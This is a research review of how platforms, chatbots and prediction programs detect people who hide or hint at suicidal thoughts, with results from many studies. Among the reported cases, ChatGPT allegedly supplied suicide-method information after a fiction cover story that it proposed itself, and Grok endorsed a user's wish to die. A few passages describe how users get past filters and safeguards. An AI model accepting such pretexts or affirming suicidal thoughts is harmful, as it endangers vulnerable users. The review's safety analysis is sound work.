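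The most direct response is to have the filter rely on features that are hard to fake. In the worked example, if each point took 2 units of effort to remove instead of 1, the user at 12 would need more than 4 units to get below the original threshold of 10. The post would stay blocked, and the platform would not have to flag anyone at 8 or 9. Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A spammer whose message contains a link to malware can't easily remove the link, because the message has no purpose without it. Their method beat a standard classifier when spammers gamed the filter even slightly, and also when the estimates of how hard it was for spammers to change their messages were substantially wrong.

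Features that a writer can't leave out are hard to find when the filter is trying to detect a thought. A spammer has to include the link, but a person with suicidal thoughts rarely needs to write any particular word. The most reliable substitutes for a person's cooperation also tend to be intrusive, such as the blood test for drinking.

Platforms could instead reduce v, the value of getting past the filter. If passing were worth only 1 to the user at 12, that user would have no reason to make a change costing slightly more than 2, even with the threshold at 10. Chancellor's proposal to show links to help rather than block a search works this way. This approach works poorly for malware, because the platform can't make passing worthless to the spammer without blocking the link. It is more promising when the platform flags people in order to help them.

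### How well do language models read coded language?

Language models handle coded language much better than lists of banned words, because they can use the rest of the sentence. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) collected 80 tweets about opioids and 80 about other things, then replaced the slang in all of them with made-up slang. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still found 59% of the opioid tweets on average, while a word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration found 10%. Of the tweets the models flagged, 98% were about opioids.

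Both of the models' figures would probably be lower on a real platform. Half of the test tweets were about opioids, but among nearly 6,000 real tweets containing one ambiguous slang word, only 0.5% were. False positives would therefore make up a much larger share of what the models flagged. The researchers also changed only the slang in each tweet, while someone trying to avoid detection could remove the other clues too.

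A larger test used coded language that people had written themselves. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, had two people label 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 45% of which contained coded expressions. They then asked three language models to find the coded posts, with and without a description of the general ways people encode meaning. They repeated the test on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, about half of them coded. The table shows the share of posts each model classified correctly.

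| Model | English, no description | English, with description | Chinese, no description | Chinese, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 54.9% | 62.9% |

Calling every Chinese review uncoded would have been right 51% of the time, and without the description, two of the models did only slightly better. A platform that tests its moderation only in English could badly overestimate how well it works in other languages.

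The models were worse at identifying the coded words than at noticing that a post contained some. With the description, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the coded expressions, up from 48%, but the share of its findings that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. Firoozfar and colleagues advise against using such a detector to remove posts automatically, partly because of the false positives. A post that contains a coded expression also isn't necessarily harmful, since vulnerable people use the same methods to protect themselves.

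Heavier disguise makes a message harder to detect, but it can also make it harder to read. For *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised each one in seven ways, at five levels of intensity. They tested seven language models on the resulting 700 items. As the disguise increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and the models' ability to reconstruct the original words fell significantly in 33. In terms of strategic classification, losing readers is one of the disadvantages of changing a post, and it limits how far someone seeking a wide audience will go. However, the readers in this experiment were also language models, so it did not measure how much harder the disguised messages were for people to understand.

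*Hatevolution* also tested whether detection declines as ordinary language changes. Di Bonaventura and colleagues report that most of the 20 models they tested were worse at identifying hateful Reddit posts from 2022 than those from 2017. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4o's score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

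Much of this decline may come from changes in the sample rather than changes in language. One small model labelled almost nothing as hateful, and its scores imply that hateful posts made up about half of the sample in 2017 but only 29% in 2022. F1 falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if a model distinguishes them from other posts as well as before. The published scores imply that GPT-4o caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, while the share of other posts it correctly left unflagged fell from about 69% to 64%. Some other models got worse at catching hateful posts, but the evidence for a general decline is weaker than the F1 scores suggest.

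The study's second experiment avoids this problem. It compared pairs of sentences that were identical except that one contained a newly coined word or meaning. Six of the 20 models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs, although both sentences meant the same thing. GPT-4o did so in 9%. Nobody had chosen these everyday new words to fool a filter, so deliberate evasion could well cause more errors.

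A platform that uses a language model can respond quickly by writing a new rule into the model's instructions, but the model may not follow it. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested over 20 models on 2,000 items under four sets of rules for imaginary settings, such as a live chat for computer games and a shopping site. Models often failed to adjust their judgements when the rules changed, especially when a rule permitted something they had learned to treat as unsafe. A model told to allow supportive discussion of suicide might therefore still flag some of it.

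### Is a person hiding suicidal thoughts playing the same game?

People who conceal suicidal thoughts resemble the users in Hardt's model in some ways. They respond to the consequences they expect from being flagged, such as an involuntary hospital stay or a delayed return from deployment. They also learn from earlier penalties, like the people in Richards's interviews who feared hospital because of a previous stay.

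In the model, a direct question is also easy to evade because saying "no" instead of "yes" takes almost no effort, so k is close to zero and v/k is very large. No threshold can then stop someone who wants to get through. A designer can only reduce what a person loses by answering honestly, or look for evidence that is harder to change.

However, the model doesn't apply to the many people who deny suicidal thoughts because they haven't had any or have forgotten them. They would give the same answer whatever the monitor did with it.

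Algospeak is meant to get past a machine and still be understood by people, so it has to balance disguise against clarity. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from everybody doesn't face that trade-off, because they can leave the subject out. But someone who writes about suicide in code on a public platform is still trying to reach other people, and may want to do so without triggering a removal or an alert. A cover story told to a chatbot differs from both cases because the machine is itself the audience.

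Above all, the model assumes that each person knows whether they want to get past the filter. Someone in distress may be ambivalent, wanting both privacy and for someone to notice. In the model, v would then be small or change sign from hour to hour. The evidence for this is indirect. Some clients in Litschi's study disclosed suicidal thoughts only after a few sessions, and many young people in McGillivray's survey said they would be more likely to tell if a professional asked. Both groups could include people who were afraid rather than ambivalent, but neither group behaves like spammers, who never want to be caught.

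A platform loses little by treating a spammer's half-hidden link as an attempt to cheat. If it treats a half-hidden remark about suicide the same way, by removing the post or restricting the account, it penalises what may be a partial disclosure and gives the person a reason to hide the next one more carefully.

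## What do chatbots miss when a user hints, gives a cover story or refuses help?

Chatbots rarely miss a plain statement of suicidal thoughts. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues opened 2,550 conversations with such a statement for their paper *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). The chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, nearly always in its first reply. Results vary much more when users only hint at their thoughts, disguise what they want or turn down help.

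### Do chatbots notice hints?

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether a user speaks openly. They wrote eight pairs of 12-message scripts in which a user develops a delusion and moves towards a harmful act, such as suicide, damaging property or cutting off their family. The scripts in each pair began with the same three messages. After that, the user in one script stated the delusion and the intention outright, while the user in the other hid them behind harmless-looking remarks and requests.

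The September 2025 study tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Another model checked each of the last six replies for a clear attempt to direct the user to professional or social support. On average, the models made such an attempt in 2.89 of the six replies with the explicit scripts and 1.55 with the implicit ones. Individual models differed even more, from 4.56 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash across both kinds of script.

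Only some of the scripts involved self-harm, so these scores don't measure how often chatbots miss suicidal hints. Every user in the study was also heading for some kind of harm, so a model that told everyone to see a doctor would have scored a perfect six.

Even when users disclose openly, how often a chatbot names the danger can depend on what they disclose. In July 2025, 43 US therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each message revealed one more risk factor for suicide, and the therapists marked whether the reply named the danger. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) estimate that the model's first reply named the danger 85% of the time when the client mentioned past self-harm without suicidal intent, but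 only 27% of the time for past suicidal thoughts.

A model can detect a risk without naming it. The odds that OLMo gave a specific contact, such as a crisis line, were 27 times as high after a mention of past suicidal thoughts as after an expression of hopelessness, so it apparently reacted to the suicidal thoughts. Hopelessness is this study's closest equivalent to an implicit cue. The published odds ratios imply that OLMo named the risk in about 48% of its first replies to hopelessness, but it was far less likely to give a specific contact.

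OLMo also became less likely to encourage further discussion as the client revealed more. After seven messages, it was 16% as likely to do so as after the first. A hint may be the start of a disclosure, and a reply that closes the subject could keep the user from disclosing the rest.

### Newer chatbots and companion apps

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested more recent products in mid-2026, including two companion apps, which people use for friendship or emotional support. A language model played six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, in 20-turn conversations. Each character had one version with passive suicidal thoughts and another with an explicit plan. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the chatbot recognised the risk, and counted its harmful behaviours, such as encouraging hopeless beliefs or discouraging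 contact with other people.

| Product | Risk fully recognised, passive thoughts | Risk fully recognised, explicit plan | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.7% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, three characters | 61.7% to 88.3% | 16.7% to 28.3% | 85.0% to 92.5% |

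Most products recognised the risk less often when the user had a plan. If explicit statements were easier to detect, one would expect the opposite. The scoring may explain part of this, because a chatbot that missed a single message about a plan could not get full marks for recognition, a rule that did not apply to passive thoughts. Users with passive thoughts also often stated them quite openly, so the table doesn't compare hints with plain statements.

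Some of the published excerpts contain hints. The 13-year-old began one conversation by saying that everyone would be better off without her, and both GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 asked about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in their first reply. But when she later said she wanted to disappear, Gemini 3.1 Pro called this a desire for peace and suggested distractions, without mentioning her safety or any crisis service. These are single examples, but they suggest that the best chatbots of mid-2026 could recognise at least familiar hints.

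Chatbots could recognise the risk and still respond harmfully. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and still produced at least five harmful behaviours in 82.5% of them. In one, the widow said she sometimes wished God would take her, and Grok replied that this was not a bad thought and that it would not tell her to see a doctor. Grok would have scored well on that conversation in a test that counted only detection.

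### Finding hints by flagging almost everyone

A classifier labels a text without having to answer it, and it can find nearly every hint if its instructions set a low enough threshold for flagging. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) tested several classifiers on 1,605 posts that expressed suicidal ideation only indirectly. It also used Reddit posts, about half from a forum on suicide and half from a general forum for teenagers. The last column below is calculated from the published scores, assuming the two kinds of Reddit post were equally common in the test.

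| Classifier | Implicit posts found | Ordinary Reddit posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, balanced instructions | 51.7% | 14% |
| GPT-5, sceptical instructions | 56.1% | 15% |
| GPT-5, highly sensitive instructions | 99.0% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced instructions | 94.0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, sceptical instructions | 97.5% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, highly sensitive instructions | 97.9% | 54% |
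| BERT, a smaller model trained on the Reddit posts | 88.5% | 2% |

Changing GPT-5's instructions raised the share of implicit posts it found from half to nearly all, but it then also flagged about four in five ordinary posts. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini did much better with balanced instructions, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it does this job. Song's system, which passes uncertain cases from BERT to a group of language models, found 99.9% of the implicit posts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the ordinary ones.

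The implicit posts behind that result are an easier test than real hints, so it doesn't show that the problem is close to solved. The posts come from DeepSuiMind, a collection that Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* A language model wrote them, following patterns drawn partly from the death version of the Implicit Association Test. That test measures reaction times, so Li's team had to translate its associations into language, for example as posts that reflect on other people's deaths.

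Posts then entered the collection only if two annotators both thought they contained suicidal ideation, which excluded any post whose hints either annotator missed. The posts in Song's test also averaged about 420 tokens, or roughly 300 words, which leaves room for many cues. A real user might give only one, in a conversation about something else.

The collection contains no harmless posts either, so a program that flagged everything would find every hint. The ordinary Reddit posts only partly make up for this, because a classifier can often tell a forum about suicide from a forum for teenagers by topic alone. A harder test would include posts by people who are sad, grieving or joking about death but not suicidal.

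### Cover stories and the Raine case

The implicit scripts in Au Yeung's study included cover stories, and the models were more likely to help with something harmful when the request looked innocent. On a scale from 0 (refused) to 2 (fully complied), their responses averaged 0.82 with the implicit scripts and 0.56 with the explicit ones.

Warnings did not always make an answer safe. In one script, a user who wanted to start a cult claimed to be planning a retreat. The model listed manipulative tactics to avoid, which still told the user what those tactics were. It later drafted an agreement for members to pool their assets.

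The best-known dispute about a cover story is the lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT, then using GPT-4o, gave him information about suicide methods after he presented his requests as fiction, and that the chatbot had first suggested this pretext. It also alleges that he had discussed suicide openly with ChatGPT and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

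OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court in November 2025. It argued that Adam had got around its safeguards, violating the terms of use, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. The two sides dispute who was responsible for the pretext and whether ChatGPT contributed to his death.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* announced that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. The update doesn't name the Raines' case or any other, and OpenAI asks readers to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out relevant facts. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

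Both sides' accounts suggest that ChatGPT had other evidence to weigh against the cover story. If the complaint is right, Adam had already disclosed his suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT's failure was to treat a later request as if he hadn't. OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times, so it had presumably picked up many signs of risk. A system that connected those signs to the later requests, within one conversation or through summaries of earlier ones, would have had good reason to doubt the cover story.

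A cover story in a user's first message is much harder to recognise, because a novelist could send the same words. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a story about suicide and 10 of them are hiding suicidal thoughts. Software that judged honesty with 74% accuracy, the average for automated lie detection, would catch about 7 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 257 of the other 990. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A novelist would lose little by seeing a banner like Anthropic's, for example.

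### What happens after the user says no?

Even a user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts may not want the help offered. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide called it. Laws such as California's now require companion chatbots to make crisis referrals, but a referral has little effect if the user rejects it.

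In Nepal's study, a scripted user disclosed passive suicidal thoughts, active suicidal thoughts or an intention to act. Any suggestion to contact a service or another person counted as a referral, and the user declined each one in fixed words, up to ten times. After the first reply without a referral, or after the tenth refusal, the user asked to change the subject and began to talk about medieval history.

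Each of the 17 chatbots had 150 of these conversations. The main measure, persistence, was the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. It averaged 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot still recommended it after the tenth refusal.

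The table lists the chatbots from most to least persistent. The last two columns show what share of replies to a refusal asked about the user's safety or about what was stopping them from seeking help.

| Chatbot | Tested, September 2026 | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2nd | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
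| Grok 4.7 | 30th | 91.3% | 82.0% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30th | 89.3% | 96.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2nd | 54.7% | 78.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2nd | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30th | 20.7% | 54.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 30th | 26.0% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2nd | 13.3% | 66.0% | 95.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2nd | 4.0% | 4.7% | 50.3% | 2.9% |
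| ChatGPT default model | 2nd | 0.0% | 34.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 2nd | 0.7% | 8.0% | 87.8% | 9.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 2nd | 0.0% | 8.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2nd | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2nd | 0.0% | 36.7% | 97.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30th | 0.0% | 35.3% | 99.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2nd | 0.0% | 58.7% | 90.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30th | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

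The severity of the disclosure had only a modest effect on persistence, which averaged 3.0 refusals after passive thoughts and 4.3 after a statement of intent. Severity had a stronger effect after the change of subject, when chatbots returned to the referral in 40.0% of conversations that began with passive thoughts and 68.4% of those that began with intent.

Nepal's team tested an older and a newer version of each of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. Persistence fell most, by about half, in OpenAI's Sol and Luna models. Both Claude models were already close to zero, and Gemini Flash stayed near the maximum. The study can't show why persistence fell, but developers may have wanted to avoid repeating a crisis line to someone who had already rejected it.

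Everyday chatbots might behave differently. Nepal's team connected to the models directly, without hidden instructions, but an app may add its own instructions and safety features, such as Anthropic's banner.

### Why persistence is not the same as good care

A chatbot can score highly for persistence by repeating a phone number. After a user refused help, Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always kept recommending outside help, but it asked about the user's safety in only 2.0% of its replies and advised the user to move away from anything they could use to harm themselves in only 3.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was nearly as persistent, gave that advice in 97.3% of its replies.

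Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest persistence, dropped the referral after the first refusal in almost every conversation. But it asked about safety each time, and in 76% of conversations it returned to the referral after the user had changed the subject. A clinician might well prefer this to repeating the referral ten times.

Nepal's team also counted persistence in a way that penalises one sensible response. Suppose a user refuses to call a crisis line, and the chatbot asks what happened the last time they called, as a first step towards suggesting a text service. The question contains no referral, so the count stops at zero and the script changes the subject before the chatbot can suggest the service. A chatbot that simply repeated the crisis line's number would keep adding to its score.

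Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked about barriers to doing so. Nepal's team did not count replies that guessed at a barrier, for example by saying that the service was free and confidential. Guessing could help some users, but people refuse help for different reasons. Someone who dreads another involuntary hospital stay needs a different answer from someone who thinks nothing will work.

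Programmes such as Question, Persuade, Refer teach members of the public to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and connect them to it. Persuading someone involves finding out what keeps them from accepting help, and both the most and the least persistent chatbots neglected this. Nepal and colleagues found no chatbot that was at once persistent, attentive to safety, clear about its own limits and curious about what keeps a person from accepting help.

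Dropping the subject has risks too. The chatbots that stopped referring users to help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80). This could encourage someone to confide only in a chatbot, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes happened to her daughter. However, the finding depends on a language model's judgement of which replies present the chatbot as support, and four models that coded the same sample put anywhere from 14.5% to 35.0% of replies in this category.

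The study also can't show which approach leads more people to accept help. Some real users would change their minds, or close the app in irritation at hearing the same advice ten times, but the scripted user did neither. If repeated referrals annoy people, they might also learn not to mention suicidal thoughts in their next conversation, and a study of single conversations wouldn't detect that.

### What can simulated users show?

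Researchers can't ethically expose people in crisis to a chatbot that might harm them, so most of these tests use simulated users. The tests differ in how much those users reveal.

| Test | Who plays the user | What the user reveals | Includes users without any risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues | Fixed scripts | Delusions and harmful intentions, openly or in disguise | No |
| Judd and colleagues | Therapists and trainees, rewording scripts | One more risk factor in each message | No |
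| Liao and colleagues | A language model with six characters | Passive suicidal thoughts or an explicit plan | No |
| Nepal and colleagues | Fixed scripts | Suicidal thoughts in the first message | No |
| Bentley and colleagues | Language models with ten profiles | Varies from little to a great deal | Yes |

The last of these tests, VERA-MH, is the only one designed to vary openness as a trait of the user. Its profiles combine different levels of suicide risk with different levels of disclosure. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked whether the test works as intended. They generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and Gemini 3 Pro preview, and three clinicians from a group of six rated each one. All six worked for Spring Health, which developed the test.

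The ratings of the chatbots were fairly reliable. The clinicians largely agreed with one another (0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model that applied the same criteria agreed with their consensus (0.81). By the model's ratings, the most common serious failure was not properly checking whether the user was suicidal or unsafe when there were signs of risk, which happened in half of the 90 conversations.

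The simulated users were less convincing. The clinicians' ratings of how much a user disclosed matched the intended level (low, moderate or high) only 36.5% of the time, close to the one-third expected from picking a level at random. Most mismatches were one level apart, but a profile meant to be guarded could easily produce a fairly open user, or the reverse. A chatbot's score with supposedly guarded users is therefore weak evidence of how it handles people who hold back.

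The clinicians and the model that rated the chatbots also agreed more closely when users disclosed a lot than when they disclosed less. The groups were small, but if the pattern holds, the automated ratings are least reliable where the risk is hardest to see. Bentley and colleagues have since changed the simulated users, partly to make them less repetitive, so later versions may do better.

If a user never says anything that suggests risk, VERA-MH rates the chatbot "Not Relevant" on every count as long as it raises no false alarm. This is reasonable because the chatbot had nothing to detect, but it means a chatbot could get a perfect score and still miss everyone at risk who stays silent.

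Missed hints and nondisclosure can greatly reduce a chatbot's overall sensitivity. In a hypothetical group of 100 users with suicidal thoughts, 40 say so, 30 hint and 30 reveal nothing. A chatbot that picks up every plain statement and half of the hints will detect 55 of them. Picking up every hint would raise the total to 70, but the chatbot couldn't detect the other 30 from their messages, however well it read them. Existing tests can't provide the real numbers because the researchers decide in advance how many simulated users will disclose.

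Simulations can show whether a chatbot asks a direct question when a user shows a weak sign of risk. Half of the VERA-MH conversations lacked such a question. But a simulated user's answer depends on what its designers told it to do, so simulations can't measure how often asking would work.

Bentley's team wants to compare simulations with real conversations, which would show how people actually hint, refuse help and change the subject. But researchers can't tell from a transcript whether someone who never mentioned suicide was thinking about it. For that, they would need a second source of information, as Nevin had in soldiers' medical records. For instance, they could invite users to take a confidential survey after a conversation and compare the answers with the transcript. The survey would still miss people who also conceal their thoughts from researchers.

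## Can a safeguard work without relying on what the user says?

A service can avoid relying on the user's word in two ways. It can infer what it needs to know from other signals, as ChatGPT does when it estimates a user's age from how they use it, or it can ask the user to verify a claim, for example by uploading a passport. Inference requires no action from the user but is often wrong. Verification is usually more accurate, but it only works for facts that can be documented, such as a date of birth or a job. No document shows whether someone is suicidal, so a chatbot can only infer it, and many of the most useful signals are things the person has already told someone.

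### Notes that carry over between conversations

A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh can miss a danger that the user described the week before. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which carry information about suicide, self-harm or harm to others into later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), when a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about them. OpenAI keeps the note for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. If the note is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later conversation, ChatGPT takes it into account, and may refuse part of a request or guide the user towards help. OpenAI says the notes are not meant for general personalisation.

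OpenAI tested the system on conversations designed to be difficult. When the warning signs were spread across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In long single conversations, the gains were 50% and 16%, respectively.

These percentages don't show how often ChatGPT still fails, because OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. If ChatGPT had responded safely in 40% of the suicide and self-harm cases, a 39% improvement would raise that to about 56%, and it would still fail in about 44%. If it had started at 70%, it would now fail in about 3%.

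The gains limit how high the earlier rates could have been, since no rate can exceed 100%. Before the update, ChatGPT responded safely in at most 72% of the suicide and self-harm cases (1 / 1.39) and 66% of the cases of harm to others (1 / 1.52). If OpenAI meant percentage points, the limits are 61% and 48%.

The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistake in a note can affect several later conversations. Users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the notes. But that result doesn't measure how often a note makes ChatGPT needlessly cautious with someone like a crime novelist, whose earlier conversations may be full of murder plots.

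Safety summaries still depend on what the user writes. They can help with someone who hints at suicidal thoughts on Monday and hides them on Thursday, but if a person has never hinted at them, there is nothing to summarize.

### Predicting suicide from health records

Hospitals and insurers also keep records of people's histories, and researchers have trained many programs to predict suicide from them. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed whole groups of people, the programs flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide (sensitivity) and left 95% of the others unflagged (specificity). Assuming that 0.7% of patients die by suicide within a year, 6% of the patients flagged would die by suicide in that time (positive predictive value).

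By comparison, expressed suicidal ideation had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86% in the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled. The programs found a similar share of the deaths with far fewer false positives, but the two reviews covered different patients and follow-up periods. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the programs are no better than traditional risk questionnaires, and they rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

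Programs found 82% of self-harm cases in studies that compared known cases with selected controls, but only 46% in studies that followed whole groups. This difference resembles the spectrum effect.

Suicide is much rarer in the general population than among the patients in these studies. Suppose a government ran such a program on the records of 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 will die by suicide in the next year, the 0.01% rate that Spittal and colleagues use for the general population. With the pooled figures, the program would flag 45 of the 100 and miss 55. It would also flag 5% of the other 999,900, or 49,995 people. The positive predictive value would be 45 out of 50,040, or 0.09%, about one death for every 1,100 people flagged.

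The same program does better among people who have just left a psychiatric hospital, about 0.5% of whom die by suicide within a year. Roughly 4% of those flagged would die by suicide, but more than half of the deaths would still be among people the program had rated as low risk.

Spittal and colleagues therefore advise against using these programs for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. It is reasonable to disagree with them about cheaper responses, such as a friendly phone call. In one of the studies, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. The programs would still be wrong about most of those patients, but that would matter much less with a phone call than with a hospital stay.

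Few studies test a program and a direct question on the same people. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, from 2026, tested both on 26,896 emergency department visits by American Indian patients. Staff asked patients the ASQ, a short set of screening questions about suicide, and a program scored their health records. The researchers then checked which visits were followed by a suicide attempt or death within 90 days.

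| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening questions | 17.8% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Program, high-risk patients only | 42.9% | 95.5% | 3.5% |
| Program, medium- and high-risk patients | 78.2% | 75.1% | 1.2% |

At the stricter threshold, the program found more than twice as many cases as the questions did, with only slightly more false positives. None of the patients who died by suicide had screened positive at any visit in the 90 days before their death. The estimates are imprecise because only 55 patients attempted or died by suicide, but they suggest that records can identify some people whom the questions miss.

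### How much of a record is an earlier disclosure?

The program in the emergency department study used earlier screening results, so some of its success may have come from patients who had said yes at a previous visit. A health record contains many such disclosures. A diagnosis of depression or a prescription usually means that the patient once described their symptoms to a doctor. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* describes a program that identified 53% to 62% of teenagers who later attempted suicide, at a specificity of 90%. Previous diagnoses and medication were among its important predictors.

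Records can therefore uncover a new concealment more easily than a lifelong one. Suppose 100 people conceal suicidal thoughts from a nurse today, and 60 of them have told some other doctor in the past. If a program flags half of those 60 but only a tenth of the other 40, it finds 34 people whom the nurse's question missed. Thirty of the 34 had already told someone. (These numbers are invented.)

Some entries in a medical record don't require the patient to disclose anything. If an ambulance crew brings in an unconscious patient, the hospital will record the injury whether or not the patient ever talks about it. But roughly half of the people who die by suicide have no known history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, according to the University of Utah. A program that uses medical records has much less information about these people, particularly if they rarely saw a doctor.

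Phones and wearable devices could in principle fill this gap by tracking signals such as movement and sleep, but the evidence so far is discouraging. The 2025 review *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research* describes a study in which a model that used people's answers to short, repeated phone surveys reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.84, while a model that used only sensor data reached 0.56, barely better than chance. In another study, adding sensor data to people's mood ratings lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.70, possibly because the extra data was mostly noise.

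Researchers have tested sensors only a few times, and better devices may do more. But studies that try to predict suicidal ideation have a deeper problem, because researchers usually find out who had it by asking. If a participant conceals suicidal thoughts, researchers record them as having none and train the model to treat their sleep and movement as those of a healthy person. Spittal and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only suicides and self-harm treated in hospital. The reaction-time tests of suicidal associations are also meant to work without honest answers, but their results have been inconsistent.

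### Guessing a user's age

Age is easier to predict than suicidal ideation because it is far more stable and a service can check it. In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting the age of ChatGPT users (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long their account has existed. It can overrule the date of birth a user gave at sign-up.

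Since August 2026, users have automatically received ChatGPT for Teens if they say they are 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). This version has stricter limits on sensitive content and on behaviour that imitates a friend.

The best-known error rate comes from the Wall Street Journal. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, which summarises the Journal's report, says the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder adds that the rate was about 12% "at times" and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults. The figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, so the system may have improved since.

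The system can also mistake adults for minors. ChatGPT now has over a billion weekly users, so if about 900 million are adults, every 1% of adults it misjudges is 9 million people. Suppose it wrongly placed 5% of adults in the teen version and correctly placed 88% of the 100 million minors there. Then 88 million of the 133 million people in the teen version, or 66%, would be minors. That positive predictive value is far higher than any suicide program achieves in the general population, mainly because about one user in ten is a minor.

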